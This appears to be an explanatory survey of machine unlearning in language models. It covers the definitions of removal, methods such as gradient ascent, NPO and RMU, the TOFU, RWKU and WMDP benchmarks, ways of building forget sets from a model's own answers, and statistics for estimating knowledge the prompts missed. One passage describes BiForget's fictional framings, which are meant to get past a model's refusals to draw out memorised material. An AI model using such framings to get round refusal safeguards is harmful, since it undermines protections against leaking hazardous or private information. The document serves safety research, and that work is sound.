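# Removing knowledge from a language model when only its own outputs show what it knows

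## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, from which it learns facts about people, passages from books and a good deal of technical knowledge. Someone will later want some of this removed, such as a private person's address, a copyrighted novel or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. What counts as losing knowledge is not fully settled, and a method can succeed by one standard but fail by another.

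### How a model holds what it learned

A language model consists mostly of weights, usually billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

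*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes how a model makes a single prediction. The model encodes the text so far into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and its last component computes the next token from that list. A model can therefore reproduce a memorised sentence only if the representation at each point carries information about the words still to come. For example, to complete a sentence about the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) with "1948", the model needs a representation just before the year that contains enough information to identify 1948. Researchers call such intermediate numbers activations. The model computes them from its weights, which the developer stores, and they exist only while the model processes a text.

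The fact that the WHO was founded in 1948 is spread across many weights, which also help to produce many unrelated answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this knowledge "latent and distributed" and say this is why its scope is hard to inspect directly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that different pieces of knowledge occupy overlapping parts of the model's representations, which makes it hard to disturb one without affecting others.

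The obvious way to remove knowledge from a model is to delete the unwanted text from its training data and retrain it, but this is usually too expensive. The data is also often unavailable, since many people who modify models work from published weights whose training data was never released. Even a developer who has the data must find every relevant passage, and a model may have learned one piece of knowledge from many passages. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares this search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

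### Three goals

The least demanding goal is that the model no longer gives the information when someone asks for it. A change that achieves only this is suppression, because the weights may still hold the information and a different question may bring it out. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of a model that declines every question about a certain person. Its refusals don't show whether the information can still be extracted.

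A more ambitious goal is for the model to behave as if certain documents had never been in its training data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formally defines unlearning as minimizing the distance D(p_u, p*) between the edited model's output distribution, p_u, and that of a model retrained without the documents, p*. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which makes the edited model statistically identical to the retrained one, from approximate unlearning, which nearly everyone pursues and which only requires the two to behave alike.

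By this standard, a blanket refusal is a failure, since a model that had never read about a person would have no reason to refuse questions about them. Checking whether a model meets the standard requires a reference model, meaning a comparable model that never learned the target knowledge, and these seldom exist outside controlled experiments. Even when the two models' outputs are similar, the unlearned model can still retain traces of what it learned. Shkabrii and colleagues use a test in which researchers add random noise to some training examples, unlearn those examples, and then check whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights). Earlier work had found that existing unlearning methods could leave the noise detectable. In Shkabrii and colleagues' comparison, only their proposed method made it undetectable while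 keeping the model nearly as useful as before.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) set the goal that a model's weights should carry no information about a fact after the edit. Their example is whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but we can imagine a second world where it was founded in 1949 and the training text reported that year instead. Suppose a model is trained in each world and both go through the same unlearning process. If the process has removed the fact, the two sets of weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that is predictable from the year.

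In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. The process fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally likely answers it runs from 0 to 1 bit. At 1 bit the weights settle the question. At 0, an inspector with unlimited skill and full access to the weights could do no better than toss a coin. A change that meets this condition is removal in the strict sense.

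Deeb and Roger note that the definition applies only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge of history, for example, rules out a WHO founded a million years ago, and no edit should be expected to erase that knowledge. The quantity also can't be computed for a real model, because nobody can train the model again in a world where the answer was different, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly by training the edited model further. They grant that safety may not need such a strong standard, and that information may only have to be hard enough to reach. They aim higher because it has proved difficult to measure how hard information is to reach, and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

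### One document, many statements

The difference between removing a document and removing a fact matters most when many documents state the fact. The WHO's founding year, for example, appears in encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports. If a developer removed one encyclopedia entry from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, the result would perfectly match a model that had never been trained on the entry. It would still give 1948 as the founding year, because the other sources state it.

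Xu and colleagues distinguish two forget sets. The "real" set contains only passages that occur word for word in the training text. The "ideal" set adds everything equivalent in meaning, such as paraphrases and logical consequences, even if it occurs nowhere in the training text. An edit that covers only the original wording may suppress that wording but leave the information intact, so that a rephrased question can recover it.

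For the same reason, testing whether a document was in the training data does not help much here. Deeb and Roger note that such tests estimate the chance that a particular text was absent from that data, not whether the model knows the fact. These amount to the same question only for someone like the private individual Maini and colleagues describe, who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They ask what it would even mean for a model to forget a former president.

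### Forget sets, retain sets and the common methods

Nearly all unlearning methods train the model further on two sets of examples. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Neither has to come from the original training data, and the choice of both strongly affects what else the model loses. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, using general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The models kept their knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what they knew about introductory virology and computer security, which the retain set did not protect.

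Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set and pushes the loss up. The loss has no ceiling, so the updates go on pushing after the answer has become improbable, and unrelated knowledge suffers. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

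Loss_GD = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain

The coefficient α sets how much the retain set counts. At α = 0 the formula reduces to gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the runaway push differently, by comparing the edited model with the original. If p is the probability the edited model gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability the original gave, the loss for that answer is

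Loss_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

with β a positive constant. At the start p equals p₀, and the method pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As p falls the ratio shrinks, and the push fades towards nothing. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO drives a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, trains a model's activations instead of its answers. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, scaled up by a constant, and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. Later layers then cannot use the activations they receive for forget-set text. Li and colleagues concede that because RMU changes the weights of only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

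Refusal tuning is the simplest of the five. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a stock reply such as "I don't know". The loss does not include the correct answer.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU and refusal tuning as methods intended to suppress it. But they review a growing body of work suggesting that the removal methods often end up suppressing knowledge too.

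### Three benchmarks

TOFU is one of three benchmarks that recur in this research. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then trained models on the pairs, so they controlled the only source of every fact. The task is to remove a model's knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the result is compared with a model that was never trained on those authors.

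RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, uses 200 famous people as targets and supplies no text to forget or retain. Its 13,131 test items include fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the knowledge despite the edit.

WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge itself. Each question has four choices, so a model that lacks the knowledge being tested should score about 25%.

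Results on the TOFU benchmark give a rough idea of how much the methods differ. Kim and colleagues tested four of them on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs about 20 authors as the forget set. The table shows the average per-token probability of the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's wording that appeared in the model's output.

| Method | Probability, authors to forget | Probability, authors to keep | Wording recovered, authors to forget | Wording recovered, authors to keep |
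|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it should have kept almost as badly as its knowledge of the target authors. So did NPO, despite its theoretical advantage, though Shkabrii and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on settings and that one run per method is not enough to rank the methods reliably. In the refusal-tuning row, the model's outputs suggested it had forgotten everything, including the authors it was meant to keep, yet it still gave the correct answers an average per-token probability of 0.67. The training probably changed mainly how a reply begins, so once the first words of the true answer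 are in place, the rest follows much as before.

### When the same questions write the list and the test

In those runs, the experimenters had a complete list of what to remove because they had planted the facts themselves. A developer handling a real request has no such list. As Kim and colleagues observe, people can specify the details they want deleted, but they cannot see which details the model memorised. The natural solution is a self-elicited forget set, where the developer prompts the model about the target and treats its answers as the list.

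The developer also has only the model's answers to show whether the edit worked, so the test can miss what the original prompts missed. Suppose a model holds fifty facts about someone and the prompts bring out forty. The developer makes the model unlearn those forty, asks the same kind of questions, and gets none of them back. The other ten were never targeted, and the test doesn't detect them because it uses the same kind of prompts that failed to bring them out the first time.

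The knowledge to be removed can itself be defined by the model's outputs. Kim and colleagues count a fact as memorized if the model consistently reproduces it under their prompting. This criterion is reasonable for someone who cares about what the model reveals to users who ask in similar ways. It cannot support a claim about the weights, because a fact that stays in the weights but never appears in the outputs does not count as memorized.

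RWKU has a milder form of the problem. Jin and colleagues propose that the original model write its own forget text about each person. Their test questions come from an outside source, Wikipedia passages that GPT-4 turned into questions, but they kept only those that one model, LLaMA3 8B, already answered correctly. This filter ensured that there was something to forget, but it also excluded any fact the model held and did not produce when asked.

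The error makes removal look more successful than it was. The fewer facts the first round of prompts brings out, the fewer the second round can check for after removal. If the first round found none, the removal would pass the test regardless of what the model still knew.

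## Building a forget set by prompting the model

The removal and the test both depend on the first round of prompts, so researchers have put growing effort into that round. They began with fixed questions and moved on to generated textbooks, automated searches for better instructions, and a pipeline that splits a model's answers into individual facts.

### Fixed questions and textbook chapters

The simplest procedure is to ask the model a fixed set of questions once. Jin and colleagues did this for RWKU, using hand-written templates about each famous person and keeping the model's replies as the forget set. When Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, they got 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, ten times as many as TOFU itself has for them. Many of the questions are open-ended, such as how an author's style developed over a career. A model can answer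 these whether or not it learned anything about the subject, so a set this large probably contains many made-up answers.

The approach assumes that the same questions work for every target and that the model's first reply fairly represents what it knows. Xie, Teng and colleagues (*Reveal and Release*, 2025) warn that a single pass through fixed templates may capture only a narrow part of the model's knowledge.

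In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the questions with a writing task that needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, first lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then writes five textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in all. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

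The subdomains and reading levels are there to force variety. To see whether variety helps, Zhu and colleagues removed the intermediate steps one at a time, until the model was simply writing chapters about the whole domain. They scored each version by Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the texts share, and by a combined unlearning score:

U = −0.5 · S_f + 0.5 · S_r

Here S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the target domain, and S_r is the average percentage change on tests of general ability. Dropping all the steps made the text more repetitive in every domain. The unlearning score fell from 28.1 to 21.7 for the Harry Potter novels and from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity, but barely changed for cybersecurity. In biosecurity, though, the most repetitive version scored higher than the two intermediate ones. Variety seems to help, but it only loosely predicts how well a forget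 set works.

A broad forget set also includes material that has little to do with the target. One of the published samples from the biosecurity textbook uses tea-drinking to teach young readers how different cultures stay healthy, so unlearning it does nothing for biosecurity.

Still, generated text can work better than the original documents. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to remove Harry Potter knowledge from Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. When they used excerpts from the novels as the forget set, the model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 75% to 21%. When they used the generated textbook, accuracy fell only to 73%, and the model lost more of its Harry Potter knowledge. The excerpts may have done so much damage because much of a novel is ordinary English prose, whereas the textbook states facts about the books.

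### Searching for prompts that reveal more

The textbook procedure uses the same prompts regardless of how well they work, while Xie and colleagues search for prompts that make the model display as much of the target behaviour or skill as possible. Their targets are writing toxic text, recognising people's names in a passage, and programming.

They score each candidate instruction on the text it produces. Relevance, τ, comes from an automatic scorer, such as a toxicity classifier or a set of tests that the generated code has to pass. Diversity, v, is the Vendi score, which works roughly as a count of distinct replies: ten near-copies score close to 1 and ten unrelated replies close to 10. The two combine in a weighted harmonic mean:

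Score = 1 / (α/v + (1 − α)/τ)

where α sets the weight on diversity. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an instruction cannot win with text that is varied but off the subject.

Trying every instruction would take too long, so a small neural network learns to predict the scores, and the search concentrates on instructions whose predicted score is high or still uncertain. The best instruction in each round generates a batch of data. The next round measures diversity against all the data collected so far, which should push the search towards parts of the target that earlier instructions missed.

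In practice, the winning instructions in the three toxicity rounds were almost identical, each asking for something toxic and insulting. Most of the variety in the nearly 90,000 replies must therefore have come from the opening lines, which Xie and colleagues took from existing collections of online text. They acknowledge that the search does not always find good instructions. The method also needs a scorer that can recognise the target, which they consider a mild requirement because any evaluation needs one too. That is reasonable for toxicity. For facts about a private person, a scorer could check that a sentence mentions the person, but it would need the missing list of facts to check whether the sentence was true.

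BiForget, from Xu and colleagues, first prompts the model being edited for a list of the characters, objects or concepts central to a domain. It then uses these in further prompts, for example to have the model explain the significance of each one in two or three sentences. A filter discards replies that fall outside the domain. The prompts run at several temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.2. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, while higher values produce less likely text, including rarer facts and more made-up claims.

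A second stage uses harder prompts, because Xu and colleagues expect ordinary ones to miss some of what the model has memorised. A thousand of these use fictional framings meant to keep the model from refusing to answer. Another thousand ask for question-and-answer pairs, and BiForget keeps the pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, taking this as a sign of memorisation.

The evidence for the second stage is weak. On Harry Potter, adding it moved a measure of privacy leakage from −24.5 to −15.1, where zero is ideal. But Xu and colleagues ran this test with gradient ascent, which had left the model scoring zero on the material it was supposed to keep, so it is hard to conclude much from the result. Fictional framings also lead the model to invent events. In one published sample, Harry Potter negotiates a contract with a character who exists only in the prompt.

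BiForget has a separate mode for removing individual statements, which prompts the model to rephrase each one. This covers other wordings of a fact but does not find new facts, because someone must supply the statements first.

### The model's own text or another model's

Most of these procedures have the target model write its own forget set, on the theory that its text will match what it learned. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each write textbooks. They then used each model's textbooks to edit both Mistral and Llama with representation rerouting, which, like RMU, works on activations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

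| Model edited | Before | GPT-4o-mini's text | Mistral's text | Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 31.8% | 27.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% |

On biosecurity, Mistral forgot most when trained on its own text, and it kept more of its general ability than when trained on GPT-4o-mini's. Llama 3's text was the least effective for both models, including Llama 3 itself, so a match between writer and target doesn't explain the results. The simpler explanation is that Llama 3 wrote a poorer textbook. On Harry Potter, the writer made little difference, and all six combinations of writer and target brought accuracy down to between 24% and 27%.

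Xie and colleagues found a clearer advantage for a model's own text. They compared edits that reduced toxicity by similar amounts and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The unedited model's perplexity was 7.2. Training on the continuations in an existing dataset raised it to 10.4, but training on the model's own replies to the same prompts raised it only to 7.8. When the model's replies were to prompts from a different collection, perplexity rose to 9.6, so the choice of prompts also mattered, though somewhat less than the source of the text.

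Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument as well. Let g(q) be the average gradient from generated text with distribution q, and g_f the gradient from the real text to be forgotten, whose distribution is p_f. If gradients change smoothly as the text changes, then

‖g(q) − g_f‖ ≤ L · W₁(q, p_f)

where W₁ is a distance between the two distributions and L is a constant. Xu and colleagues reason that the target model's text should lie closer to p_f than another model's, since the target learned from the real data, and that its gradient should therefore be closer too. The first step is an assumption. The second does not follow, because the formula only sets a ceiling on each error, and the text with the lower ceiling can still have the larger error.

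The experiment gives some support to this. For Harry Potter, the target's text was closer to the subject (a distance of 14.9) than text by Llama 3 (18.0) or Qwen2.5, a larger model from Alibaba (19.7). The gap of 3.1 between the target and Llama 3 is not much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 2.8 for the target's text.

A model that knows a subject poorly also writes about it poorly. The target model that Xu and colleagues used for WMDP answered 71% of the biosecurity questions correctly but only 47% of the cybersecurity ones. When they applied RMU, BiForget's text removed slightly more biosecurity knowledge than the official forget set did, but slightly less cybersecurity knowledge. They attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of cybersecurity. Using another model to write the text avoids that problem, but the text may cover things the target never learned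 and leave out things the target did learn.

### One author through CONFS

The most elaborate of these procedures is CONFS, short for "CONfession-to-Forget-Set", which Kim and colleagues designed for facts about people. The example below applies it to Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's fictitious authors. Kim and colleagues published the questions about birthplace and occupation, and the intermediate wording is illustrative.

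CONFS begins with free recall. It gives the target model only the name and prompts it for a numbered list of everything it remembers, including less common details, without speculation. The model does this five times at temperature 0.7. Five lists should bring out more than one would, since random sampling may lead to different subjects each time. Suppose one list contains the line "Hsiao Yun-Hwa is an author who was born in Taipei, Taiwan."

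GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, then converts each line into facts with a subject, a relation and an object. The example gives (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, occupation, author) and (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, birth place, Taipei, Taiwan). The object of the second fact has two parts, so a further pass splits it:

- (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, birth city, Taipei)
- (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, birth country, Taiwan)

The prompts tell GPT-4o to use only what the text states. Otherwise, GPT-4o could add its own knowledge to a list meant to reflect the target model's.

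CONFS then prompts the target model with follow-up questions, which Kim and colleagues call "reconfession". For each fact, GPT-4o decides whether the object has attributes of its own that have not come up yet. Suppose another line names one of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books. A book has a publication year, so CONFS prompts the model again with the author, the title and the missing attribute. The temperature is now 0.2, to get the model's best answer. The model replies with a year or UNKNOWN. If it gives a year, that becomes part of a longer fact, (Hsiao Yun-Hwa, authored, the book, publication year, the year).

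GPT-4o then turns the facts into questions. A simple fact gets one, such as "What is the birth city of Hsiao Yun-Hwa?", with the answer "Taipei". An extended fact gets two, here one for the title and one for the year.

The last step checks whether the target model gives the same answer again. It answers each question five more times at a temperature of 0.7, and a small language model trained to recognise contradictions compares every new answer with the recorded one. If a is the recorded answer, a₁ to a₅ are the new ones, and c is the estimated probability that two answers contradict each other, then

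h = [c(a, a₁) + … + c(a, a₅)] / 5

and the question stays in the forget set if h is below 0.7. The whole process takes about four minutes per author on one graphics processor, and more than a third of that goes on the final check.

Separate facts are easier to work with than running text because a developer can count them, check them one at a time and discard a bad one without losing the rest. But splitting text into facts can distort it. TOFU gives Dhaka as the birthplace of another of its authors, Rajeev Majumdar, but the CONFS question asks which city Majumdar is "located" in, so a place of birth has been changed into a place of residence.

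Long narratives and procedures do not fit the format, and Kim and colleagues note that they would need a different treatment. This limits CONFS mainly to the privacy requests it was built for, since a dangerous laboratory method is a procedure and a novel is a long narrative. Textbook chapters can represent both, but they mix what the model knows with filler.

CONFS also uses an outside model, GPT-4o, but only to organise the answers. This could be a privacy problem when the subject is a real person, because every detail the target model gives goes to another company's system. Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two small open-weight models and got forget sets of nearly the same quality, so a developer could keep the whole process in-house.

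### When to stop asking

No procedure can directly establish that there is no more knowledge to elicit from the model, and most use a fixed budget. RWKU runs its templates once, Zhu and colleagues stop at 4,000 chapters, and Xie and colleagues run three rounds of search for toxicity and for programming.

BiForget has the most explicit stopping rule. An encoder turns every generated passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The diversity of a set is the average distance between its passages:

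Dist = average over all pairs of (1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the numbers for two passages, and cos is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. BiForget recalculates this at intervals during the first stage and stops when it has changed by less than 0.001. The second stage then runs through its fixed number of harder prompts.

The average distance between passages can settle long before the set covers the domain, although Xu and colleagues treat a stable value as a sign of coverage. Suppose 1,000 passages state 1,000 different facts, and the average distance between them is 0.5. If another 100 passages state 100 new facts and differ from the rest by about as much, the average stays at 0.5 and the rule ends the process, even though every new passage added a fact. Any steady source of prompts will make the average settle eventually, because averages of large samples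 do. The rule therefore detects when these prompts have stopped changing the overall mix of text, which can happen while they are still producing new facts.

CONFS follows a fixed plan of five lists, then at most one extra attribute per fact. Kim and colleagues describe the follow-up questions as recursive, but their published algorithm makes a single pass. If the extra attribute for a book is its publication year, its publisher and any prize it won enter the forget set only if they appear in one of the original lists. A reply of UNKNOWN ends a line of questioning early, so coverage depends on how accurate those replies are. If the model replies UNKNOWN when asked for a year that it would have given in response to different wording, the year is left out of the forget set.

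### Memories and inventions

A language model asked for everything it remembers about someone will usually include things it made up. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that telling a model to forget statements it had never learned removed nothing and damaged its other knowledge.

The filters in the earlier procedures are poor at catching invented text. BiForget's domain filter checks the subject of a passage, so an invented scene at Hogwarts passes because it is still about Harry Potter. Its probability test is a better check, but a model tends to assign high probability to its own output, so a fluent invention can pass that test too.

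CONFS has the model answer the same question five times. Kim and colleagues take the idea from an earlier method, SelfCheckGPT, which assumes that a model gives consistent answers when it has learned something and varied answers when it is guessing. The temperature has to be high enough, because close to zero the five answers would be much the same even if the model were guessing.

The threshold is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the contradiction score is 1 for an answer that conflicts with the recorded one and 0 otherwise. If the recorded answer is Taipei, and the model says Taipei twice and names other cities three times, h is 0.6 and the question stays. It is removed only if at least four of the five answers disagree with the recorded one. Even so, the check cut the total for the 20 authors from 757 questions to 300, or 15 per author. It still removed nearly half at a threshold of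 0.9, which in this simplified case would require all five answers to disagree. The model apparently hardly ever repeated many of its original answers, though the checker may also have mistaken some differences in wording for contradictions.

This filter keeps answers that the model gives consistently, and those can be false. For example, a model might wrongly state every time that Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Tokyo. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep such statements because they define memorized knowledge by what the model reproduces. They argue that unlearning changes what a model discloses, and that users will see a false statement as readily as a true one. They add that a developer without the training data can't find out where a statement came from, since tests of whether a model trained on a particular text perform little better than chance.

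This makes sense for privacy. If a model always gives the same wrong home address for someone, both that person and whoever lives there have good reason to want it removed. But the filter can also discard true facts that the model gives only occasionally, even though a different question might elicit them reliably.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, avoid most inventions by starting from a verified list and then checking which items the model uses. They wanted code-writing models to forget outdated functions in Python libraries, and their list contained 145 such functions and their replacements. For each piece of real code where an outdated function might appear, they had the model write five completions, and they kept the example only if the function turned up. The list ensures that the function is real, and the completions show that this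 particular model uses it. The three models they tested ended up with different forget sets, of 3,043, 2,586 and 2,117 examples. The method requires someone to be able to write the list of candidates. Documentation supplies one for software libraries, but there may be nothing comparable for a private person.

### What the builders check

Most of these projects judge a forget set by the properties of its text or by how well unlearning works with it. Zhu and colleagues measured repetition and had two large models judge which of two passages was more relevant to the domain. Xie and colleagues scored relevance and diversity during the search. Xu and colleagues measured diversity, size and distance from the domain's name, explaining that there is no ideal forget set to compare against. All three groups then ran unlearning methods and reported benchmark scores.

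None of these measures shows whether the forget set contains what the target model knows. A varied, relevant textbook can omit half of what the model knows and include much that the model never learned. Benchmark scores also depend on the unlearning method, and a method such as RMU may suppress an entire subject even when the forget set covers only part of it.

Liu and colleagues confirm that the model produces each item before they try to remove it. This keeps out items the model does not produce but cannot detect items missing from the set. Kim and colleagues check for both unwanted and missing items by comparing against the facts planted in TOFU. By their strict count, the finished CONFS list contains fewer than two in five of those facts.

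## Measuring how much the prompts missed

A developer who plants facts in a model can count how many of them the forget set missed. For a real person, the developer has to estimate the gaps from the model's answers, mainly from how often the same facts recur. Either method can show that a forget set is incomplete, but showing that it is complete is much harder.

### Counting planted facts

Kim and colleagues audited several forget sets against the 400 question-and-answer pairs that the target model had learned about 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU. The model could reproduce the answers to the original questions almost word for word, so if a fact is missing from a forget set, either the prompts failed to elicit it or it was lost in later processing.

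For each planted pair, a search program retrieved the three most similar items about the same author from the forget set, and GPT-4o judged whether any of them stated the same fact. Recall, or coverage, is the share of planted pairs that had a match. Precision is the share of items in the forget set that match a planted pair.

| Forget set | Items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs compared with themselves | 400 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
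| Free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| RWKU-style templates | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| CONFS, no follow-up questions or filter | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| CONFS with follow-up questions, no filter | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 |

The first row tests the judge by giving it two identical lists. The judge, GPT-4o, failed to match about seven of the 400 pairs, so 0.983 is the practical maximum. Free recall, in which a model writes question-and-answer pairs from memory, scored far lower.

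The RWKU-style set is thirteen times the size of the finished CONFS set but covers less than half as much. By these figures, about 1,030 of its items matched a planted fact but covered only about 63 of the 400 facts, so the templates seem to have drawn out the same few facts repeatedly. The comparison may exaggerate this because GPT-4o saw only the three nearest of the 200 items per author and could have missed a genuine match that ranked fourth.

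The follow-up questions in CONFS added 123 items and about 12 planted facts. The consistency filter then removed 457 items, yet recall rose slightly, from 0.375 to 0.378. Removing items cannot add facts to a list, so this rise of about one fact in 400 must be measurement noise. The discarded items may have kept a genuine match out of the nearest three. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between CONFS and the simpler methods is far too large to explain this way.

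Under the strict matching rule, a single item must contain both the attribute and its value. If a planted answer combines several facts, one item must contain them all. For example, one planted pair identifies Behrouz Rohani as an author born in Tehran, Iran. The CONFS set received no credit for this pair, although it had items listing Tehran as his place of residence, Iran as an associated country and "author" as his occupation. Kim and colleagues found that more than half of the missed pairs had at least one component somewhere in the forget set, so they regard the score as a conservative estimate.

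CONFS matched about 151 pairs and missed 249. If at least 125 of the missed pairs left some trace in the list, at most about 124, or 31% of the total, were absent altogether. But a trace may not help much with unlearning. None of the three Rohani items gives Rohani's birthplace or the date of birth that appears in the planted question.

These scores also apply only to facts like those in TOFU, which the model learned in a single format. It would have picked up a real person's details from varied documents, some of them many times and some only once. A developer could train a copy of its own model on facts about invented people and run the same audit. A poor result would be a good reason to distrust the prompts, but a good result would be weaker evidence in their favor, because facts learned recently in question-and-answer form are probably among the easier ones to recover.

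### What one-off answers reveal

When nobody planted the facts, those that appear in only one answer are the best clue to what the prompts missed. Suppose a developer asks a model the same question n times, each answer states one fact, and the developer then sets one answer aside at random. Its fact is missing from the remaining answers only if it appears once in the whole sample. If n₁ facts appear exactly once, the chance of this is n₁/n. The answer set aside is much like a new one, so n₁/n also estimates the chance that the next answer will state a fact not yet seen.

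This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, set out the mathematics. If the model states fact x with probability pₓ, the expected total probability of the facts still unseen after n answers is

M = Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

while the expected value of n₁/n is

Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

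The sums differ only in the exponent, so the estimate is too high on average by at most 2/(n + 1), which is negligible for a large sample.

For example, suppose 200 answers state 30 different facts. Twelve facts appear once, six appear twice, two appear three times, and the other ten appear at least ten times each. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further answers should state a new fact.

The list may still contain far fewer than 94% of the facts. The missing 6% of probability could belong to 12 facts that each come up once in 200 answers, in which case the list has 30 of the 42 facts that this question can bring out, or 71%. It could also belong to 600 facts that each come up once in 10,000 answers, in which case the list has 30 of 630, or less than 5%. The number of facts seen exactly twice helps to tell these cases apart. If the missing facts each come up once in 200 answers, about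 six equally common facts should have appeared twice, as they did here. If they each come up once in 10,000, almost none should have.

### Extrapolating to a total

KnowSum, a method from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, uses all of these low counts to estimate how many items a model could still produce. It prompts the model thousands of times for items of one type, such as diseases. It then checks each item against an outside reference, merges different names for the same thing, and counts how many items appeared once, twice and so on. If nₛ is the number of items seen exactly s times, the estimated number of new items in a further t × n answers is

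N_unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k

with weights

hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

Here k is a cut-off that excludes common items, and the last factor is the probability of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1).

Without that factor, doubling the sample (t = 1) gives n₁ − n₂ + n₃ and so on. In the example above, this is 12 − 6 + 2, so another 200 answers should add about eight facts. For a longer extrapolation, such as t = 100, the first three weights would be 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, and a chance difference of one or two items would dominate the result. With k = 8, the factor reduces these weights to about 8, −26 and 52.

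Li and colleagues applied this to nine models. For diseases, they asked each model 3,000 times for a list of 50 and matched the replies to a medical catalogue of 11,872 diseases. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
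| Qwen2.5-7B | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 97% |

They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. Individual results vary more widely, from 23% to 100% for diseases and from 19% to 84% for named theorems. The measurements date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

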